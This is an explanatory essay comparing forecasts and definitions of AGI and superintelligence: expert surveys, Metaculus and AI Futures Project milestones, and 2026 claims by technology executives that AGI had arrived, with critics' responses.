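AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, respondents answered in December 2024. Their median forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

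| Survey year | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has almost halved since 2022, but this doesn't mean the answers have become more consistent. The gap shrank as both dates moved closer. FAOL was about 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 (142 years compared with 38) and about 4.1 times as far away in 2024 (74 years compared with 18). Portfolio reports that the researchers still find the size of the gap unclear and think differences in definition and wording may explain some of it.

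AI Impacts sent this survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2016, 21 per cent of the researchers it contacted responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts used to find respondents.

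The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 date isn't based on anything AI systems achieved in 2025 or 2026. It is the latest result in the series, but it doesn't show what AI researchers thought in the autumn of 2026.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both AGI and superintelligence in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, if it means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 6 per cent thought superintelligence did. A further 24 per cent expected AGI within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, so the median forecast was three to five years away.

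About 26 per cent of respondents thought that AI which improves itself with little human help already existed, slightly more than thought AGI did. The difference is only about four people, so it doesn't show which the group thinks comes first. Unlike in the AI Impacts result, the figures for AGI and superintelligence are in a sensible order. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about AI researchers in general.

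### Metaculus' two definitions of general AI

Metaculus users forecast when two kinds of general AI will be devised. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, while *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets tasks that at least some people could complete. Each question has a long list of resolution criteria, and a single system must meet all of them.

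| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense | Average 90% on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
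| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people |

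Each sentence in the language test contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to see what "it" refers to.

The two Turing tests are very different. Games at the Loebner contest never lasted more than 25 minutes, while the other test lasts two hours and its organisers instruct judges to ask interesting and difficult questions. A judge can also send a photograph and ask what is odd about it. Kurzweil and Kapor also chose two hours for each of their interviews, but allowed only text.

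The model car also makes the second question much harder. A system that has learned from repair manuals may still be unable to control a robot's fingers, and written questions can't test whether it can. Language models already do well in written exams, so the knowledge test is probably less of an obstacle. The long conversation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, because in October 2025 the site's separate question about a long adversarial Turing test had a median of May 2029, over three years before the dates given for the first general AI system.

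The second list omits the first list's conditions about *Montezuma's Revenge* and limited exposure to SAT papers, so a system could meet the harder definition and still fail the "weak" one. Metaculus users evidently think this is unlikely. In late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed median dates of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

Some people think that even the second definition is too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that meets every condition but can't develop new abilities on its own. Users gave a 76 per cent chance that the person who wrote the Manifold question would not feel comfortable calling the first system to meet the conditions AGI. The market was tiny, but the example shows that a very demanding list of tests can still omit the quality a particular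 reader cares about most.

### Why the weak question stayed open

In Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona prompt both scored above the 50% required for the silver medal. But these results are relevant to only one of the four conditions, and Jones and Bergen did not test whether either model could learn a video game.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for learning programs because the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. Building a specialised program for the game wouldn't help, because Metaculus doesn't allow separate subsystems to be combined for the different tasks. One Manifold user cited this rule and the game as reasons for betting against the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

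The SAT condition may become harder to meet as models improve. Developers probably train language models on text that includes more than ten old SAT papers. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail because its training data included too many of those papers. Someone would have to train a capable system on text without them, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do so.

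Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges approve it later, so the question could remain open for a while after a suitable system had appeared.

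The forecast has repeatedly moved later. When the Manifold question opened, the median on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. By late August 2025, it was 19 April 2027. Two months later, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed 17 October 2027. The forecast then moved to August 2028, although AI systems improved greatly over the same period.

This doesn't necessarily mean that users became more pessimistic. In August 2025 they gave a 25 per cent chance of an answer before 9 January 2026 and a 75 per cent chance before 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held those views and learned only that the question was still open in late July 2026. If the probability was spread evenly between the published dates, about 36 per cent of it was assigned to dates that had now passed. The new median would divide the remaining 64 per cent in half, which puts it in July 2029. The actual median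 in July 2026 was 11 months earlier, so users had become somewhat more optimistic than the passage of time alone would suggest.

Metaculus' forecast for the first general AI system has hardly moved. The date was July 2032 in an older copy of its questions and September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. In July, it was October 2032.

The older copy also included a forecast that superintelligence would arrive 42.2 months after weakly general AI. Its median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, which puts superintelligence in the spring of 2031, more than a year before the date forecast for the first general AI system. Adding medians is a rough method, and different people may have answered each question, but the forecasts seem to allow for a superintelligence that can't yet assemble a model car. That is reasonable if superintelligence needs only intellectual ability,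 but odd if it must include everything the average person can do.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids one difficulty in the AI Impacts questions by arranging its milestones as steps in a single process. The main ones are:

1. **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
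2. **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI can do all AI research, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
3. **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. **Superintelligence:** AI is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from a typical professional.

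An Automated Coder could be poor at conversation, law, medicine and even choosing research projects, so a company could reach this first milestone well before it had human-level AI.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports that its timelines shortened slightly again.

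Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition and work on the same model, so the two-year gap between their forecasts comes from judgement. Lifland thinks their biggest difference outside the model is intuitive. To Kokotajlo, recent progress in coding agents seems to lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how fast progress would be after the Automated Coder. The most important setting in the model is how quickly AI systems improve at "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Kokotajlo sets this at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. With all of Kokotajlo's settings, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder by one year. Changing only this setting to Lifland's value increases the interval to 1.75 years.

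Adding a year to Kokotajlo's April date puts superintelligence at about mid-2029, but this is approximate because his median for the Automated Coder also reflects considerations outside the model. In January 2026, Lifland's median dates were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, so the interval to TED-AI alone was about three years.

The choice of milestone can also change which forecaster seems more optimistic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expects the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland does but TED-AI later. A reader who saw only each person's "date of AGI" would miss this reversal.

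The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median chance of only 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI. Kokotajlo's settings give a much faster final stage, with one year from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, even though the Automated Coder needs far fewer abilities than HLMI. Definitions can't explain this difference, because starting from the less capable system should make the interval longer. The difference comes from disagreement over how strongly AI research speeds itself up, which Chalmers and Thorstad also disagree about.

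### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's views in June 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that beat most lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only an average translator would not qualify.

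The median expert gave 2050 as the date of AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so 2050 is earlier than a median without that assumption would be. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. That chance would reach 50 per cent only some time after 2050, when the conditional probability had risen to 62.5 per cent.

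The 80 per cent figure also depends on what the panel will say, because the question was whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. In an earlier forecast, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute's original report presented this as the probability of the scenario itself. But someone who is certain that 23 per cent of a divided panel will choose the rapid scenario might give it almost no chance of being the right description. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, the institute corrected the report after criticism from a blogger called titotal.

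The panel also forecast a much narrower achievement. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected a system to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected AGI about two decades later. They evidently don't think an AI that can reliably complete a day's programming would be close to outperforming good professionals in every office job.

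The experts' dates for the software tasks seem cautious compared with their own short-term forecast. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task at which a model succeeded 80 per cent of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Their median of 2030 therefore implies that they expected progress to slow or gave a lot of weight to obstacles. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so some panellists had probably answered without knowing its score.

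HLMI includes physical tasks, so the panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet in one important way. Yet the panel gave 2050 for AGI, while respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey gave 2042 for HLMI, even though they answered 16 months earlier. If the definitions alone determined the dates, the panel's would have been the earlier one. Lifland's TED-AI must match top experts rather than the 90th percentile, though only at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. His median for it in January 2026 was 15 years earlier than the panel's date for AGI.

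## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Most of these forecasters put AGI years or decades away. In September 2026 two technology executives claimed that it was already here, or practically here. Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

### Brockman and Huang

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. At a press briefing for the launch, he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

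Brockman's other remarks were just as hedged. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Gizmodo quotes him as expecting that in a couple of years people would date its creation to "about this time". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Surveys can check that prediction because it is about opinion, and in the Cybernews poll the following month, only about 22 per cent of the researchers thought AGI existed.

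Brockman came closest to a definition when the interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether AGI would have to keep learning. He answered that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns inside the model or writes itself notes. Learning had first drawn him to AI, when he read Turing's proposal to build a child machine and teach it. A spam filter also learns from its user and adapts, so to be useful, this criterion would need to state how much a machine must be able to learn, and how fast.

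Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that his post on X also promoted Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, and Huang wanted to get another 400,000 running. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had already announced AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar adds that he had recently called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he gave no standard for checking it.

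### Altman and Musk on the singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a larger claim in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The article explains the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but it doesn't quote a definition from Altman.

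The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman saw no single moment as the tipping point. It also cites his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". "Event horizon" suggests Vinge's version of the singularity and "takeoff" suggests Good's, so Altman mixed two ideas that Yudkowsky had separated. A referee would struggle to date a process with no identifiable beginning. The measurements of self-improvement that appeared in September did not show a self-sustaining loop.

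Huang took the opposite view of the singularity. He had recently dismissed such talk as speculation and invention, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian report on the podcast. That view is consistent with believing in AGI, since machines might match people without setting off runaway progress.

Elon Musk made his claim on 22 November 2026, in a reply on X to the commentator Liv Boeree. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* quotes him as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Boeree had been joking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the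 proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Musk named no model and offered no evidence in his post, so we can say only that the proof probably prompted it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence of extraordinary mathematical ability, but superintelligence covers far more than mathematics. Yann LeCun replied with a different objection, that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

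LeCun's comparison is a little unfair, because a learner driver has already spent 17 years seeing and moving about. It is also weaker if AGI is defined as covering only intellectual work, though Musk didn't define it that way. The comparison works best as a point about learning. If people need far less practice than machines to pick up a new skill, machines lack something many writers include in general intelligence.

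### What the AGI Society compared

Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, so the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, looked for standards that researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compares the public evidence about Astra with those standards. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI.

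OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores don't show how close Astra is to human level unless people have taken the same tests, because 41 per cent might be poor for a professional or better than almost anyone could manage.

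The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Results from earlier models make it plausible, but not certain, that Astra could pass a short Turing test. GPT-4.5's win rate halved without its persona prompt, and a developer may also train a newer model to be more open about being a machine. Astra was not directly evaluated on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

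The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to convert it into a form that a computer could check. Metaculus requires a single system to meet all its conditions because several systems can each do one impressive thing without any of them being general.

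### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The most widely quoted evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out what causes what, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The non-profit ARC Prize designed the games to measure part of the gap between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the player's efficiency matters as well as its success. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next.

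With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and OpenAI's software condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. Working with the Standard harness is a bit like returning to a half-solved puzzle every few minutes with only a notebook as a reminder of earlier work. Someone in that position would repeat some of the work and might have left an important fact out of the notes.

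ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different rows of the table. Changing the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result with the Standard harness. Access to its earlier reasoning evidently helped much more than extra reasoning at each move. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used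 49 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The Standard harness score is better for ranking models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions too, and Astra doesn't meet that requirement.

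To compare efficiency, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who completed that level, so Astra was compared only with successful players. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learnt to finish the games.

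This is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said when it launched the games that reaching nearly full marks on them would not prove AGI. Unlike running a shop or looking after a patient, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

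Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), made a similar point. He said ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" rather than all of human intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Jobs, coffee and a university degree

Some alternatives on the AGI Society's list would require a machine to act over a longer period or in the physical world.

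Nilsson's employment test counts the jobs that machines can do acceptably, and he preferred one system that could learn many jobs to a separate program for each. Axios reported that OpenAI's launch material included a formatted contract, a circuit-board layout and a draft tax return, but these are tasks rather than whole jobs, and the company chose them. An accountant also has to chase missing documents, notice inconsistencies in a client's account and take responsibility for the result. Scoring Astra on Nilsson's test would require a representative list of jobs and a trial in each that was long enough to reveal its mistakes.

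In the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use them. Almost any adult can do this, but a language model needs a robot body to attempt it. If the robot dropped the mug, the failure might not reflect the model's grasp of kitchens, so the test suits definitions of AGI that include physical work better than those that exclude it.

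Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. In addition to exam performance, a degree would test whether the machine could build on what it had learnt in earlier terms, work with other students and complete a project that nobody had fully specified.

The most detailed alternative comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Their list has ten tasks:

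1. Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without made-up facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
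8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said at least eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang. The list is an odd mixture for a standard of human-level ability. Most people can follow a film, but hardly anyone could win a Nobel Prize, and even fewer could also win a Pulitzer and an Oscar.

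Astra's results bear on at least two of these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning video games, though its games are simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI's use of Astra on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, though one proof doesn't show that Astra can handle every proof in the literature. The literary tasks seem further from being achieved. In late November, thezvi still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. A machine could fail both the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks and still complete eight, but only by succeeding at all the others, including the Nobel-level discovery.

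### Two graded definitions

A graded definition replaces the choice between "AGI" and "not AGI" with a scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded performance separately from generality, so that they could distinguish a superb chess program from a mediocre system with a wide range. The levels are:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
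| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's performance standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". On this scale, a form of AGI had arrived three years before Huang's announcement, and the useful question is which level Astra has reached.

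Nobody appears to have published a rating for Astra. "Competent" is a reasonable guess, given its results in mathematics and in learning games, but confirming it would require a comparison with skilled adults across a representative set of tasks. ARC Prize's tests don't provide that comparison, because their human players were members of the public and played only one kind of game.

The writer and management professor Ethan Mollick applied a very similar standard to a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 difficult assignments, and from a single prompt it turned a tiny keyboard into a games console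 and wrote six games for it. He called it "almost" AGI because it was still well below human ability at some part of many tasks. This is one expert user's impression, but unlike the four executives, he defined the term.

The other graded definition is the 100-point scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. The latest published total seems to be GPT-5's 57, from October 2025, so Astra has no published score.

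Brockman would accept a system that remembers things by writing notes, while Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that can disguise a missing ability. If note-taking had earned GPT-5 all ten of the scale's points for memory storage instead of none, its total would have risen only to 67, but its geometric mean would not have been zero.

Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes than when it also kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that notes do not fully substitute for memory. This comparison doesn't directly test long-term memory, because the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning only within a game. An experimenter could test the ability Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind by teaching a model something on Monday and seeing whether it could use it on Friday.

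### The argument that human-level AI came earlier

Some academics thought the question was settled before Astra existed. In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, answered yes. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.)

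Chen and colleagues argue that people set standards for machines that no human could meet. Nobody expects a physicist to speak every language, or denies that she is intelligent because she sometimes misremembers a date. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking. People judge one another's intelligence by what they do, and language models now do well in conversation, examinations and some research. Chen and colleagues conclude by the same reasoning that the models have general intelligence.

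They are right that a fair standard can't require perfection, because many lawyers would also fail a standard that ruled out intelligence over one invented legal case. Their conclusion also fits the lower levels of the DeepMind scale.

But a machine's gaps may differ in kind from a person's. A physicist who speaks no Portuguese can take lessons and remember them, while a model that can't store new memories has no way to fill its gaps, however much it knew at the start. The definitions used by ARC Prize and by Hendrycks and colleagues both include the ability to learn or retain new things, so a critic who uses either can accept everything Chen and colleagues report about the models' performance and still reject their conclusion.

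LeCun's point about driving leads to a similar disagreement. Chen and colleagues don't think intelligence requires a body, and it would be strange to deny that a completely paralysed person is intelligent. But if LeCun is right that teenagers learn new physical skills with far less practice than machines, that gap would matter even to people who agree that intelligence doesn't require a body.

Another expert quoted by ACS called the hype around Astra misleading because it moves "far too quickly" from particular tests to an "AGI era". This criticism also applies to some extent to the *Nature* comment, although Chen and colleagues rely on many kinds of performance rather than a single benchmark.

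### Whether critics keep moving the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics move the bar. When a machine beats the world chess champion or passes for human in conversation, the critics say the task never required intelligence. ARC Prize is now on its third generation of puzzles, and it responded to Astra's success by thinking about the next one.

The usual reply is that the earlier tests were poor proxies, as chess turned out to be. A critic who learns this and looks for a better test is correcting a mistake. But the reply is fair only if the critic can name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and the machine still lacks, and did not promise in advance to accept the result.

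ARC Prize deserves credit for saying, before any model came near full marks on its benchmark, that full marks would not prove AGI. Marcus also deserves credit for keeping to the same standard, at least since the end of 2024, when he and Brundage wrote down ten tasks, a pass mark and a deadline. He answered Huang with the same list.

The complaint still has some merit. ARC Prize uses its tests to measure the remaining gap between people and machines, so it replaces each test once machines have mastered it. Such a series can show that the gap has narrowed, but no single test in it can show that the gap has closed. Researchers could show that only by trying hard, and failing, to find something that people learn easily and machines don't.

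The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. None of the reported evidence shows that Astra does this, and neither Brockman nor Huang claimed that it did. Brockman said that OpenAI had once imagined a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He is surely right, but that doesn't explain why Astra should count as AGI when it hasn't met the charter's condition.

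Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has shifted since it appeared only in technical papers. Because it has shifted in both directions, complaints about other people's inconsistency don't help much. It is more useful to ask anyone who says that AGI has or hasn't arrived which definition they would have accepted a year ago.

### The definition in the Microsoft contract

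Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but for several years those rights did not extend to AGI. Because a great deal of money could depend on how AGI was defined, OpenAI had a reason to announce it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the announcement.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, which relies on documents reported by The Information. Altman kept this meaning separate from his ordinary use of the term, explaining in a footnote to his essay *Three Observations* that what he wrote about AGI was not meant to alter the definitions in the Microsoft agreement.

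A profit threshold has the advantage that accountants can check it, but it is poor evidence of intelligence. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that economic value depends on what people want, so it can change while the system stays the same. If a competitor halved its prices, OpenAI's models might earn less and move further from "AGI" without losing any ability. A company can also make large profits without AGI, as Apple does by earning about $100 billion a year, mostly from selling phones.

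In October 2025 the companies revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Experts can weigh evidence that a profit figure leaves out, but they still have to decide what AGI means, and a panel with Chen on it might reach a different verdict from one with LeCun. The committee for Kurzweil and Kapor's wager faces a similar problem, but it at least has written rules about judges, interviews and votes.

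The clause now seems to be gone. In his interview with Brockman, Thompson said that AGI was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman did not correct him. If Thompson is right, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without having to prove to a panel that AGI had arrived or affecting Microsoft's rights.

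## Why the dates differ

Huang and Brockman put the arrival of AGI in 2026, while the latest AI Impacts survey puts the full automation of labour in 2098. The table lists the main criteria behind such dates.

| Criterion | Who set it | What an observer would have to see | Date forecast or reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute imitation game | Turing, 1950 | Average judges identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time | Forecast for about 2000; passes claimed in 2014 and 2025 |
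| Test with no questions barred | Turing, 1952 | A machine fools a considerable proportion of a jury | 2052 at the earliest |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1960s | A machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge, 1993 | A mind surpasses human minds | 2005 to 2030 |
| Two-hour Turing test | Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | A computer convinces two judges out of three and ranks level with or above two of three people | Kurzweil: by the end of 2029; Kapor: not by then |
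| Kurzweil's Singularity | Kurzweil, 2005 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence | 2045 |
| Infinite output on a growth curve | Roodman, 2020 | Nothing, since output can't be infinite | Median 2047 |
| HLMI | AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| FAOL | AI Impacts | Machines could do the same in every occupation | Median 2098 |
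| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | One system meets four conditions, including a video game | Median August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | One system meets four harder conditions, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
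| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert: 2050, if before 2100 |
| AGI | Huang, 2026 | Not stated | September 2026 |

Even the claims in the top row are open to dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says no reported test has followed Turing's rules.

Huang's row has no condition because he gave none. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's complaint that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

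### Criteria that include other criteria

If any machine that meets criterion A must also meet criterion B, then A can't be met before B. For example, a machine that outperforms the best lawyers also outperforms typical lawyers, so a consistent forecast can't give an earlier date for outperforming the best lawyers than for outperforming typical ones. For the same reason, the chance that a machine has outperformed the best lawyers by a given year can't be higher than the chance that one has outperformed typical lawyers.

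A reader can use this rule to find mistakes without knowing anything about AI. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys broke it by predicting that every occupation would be automated decades after every task was.

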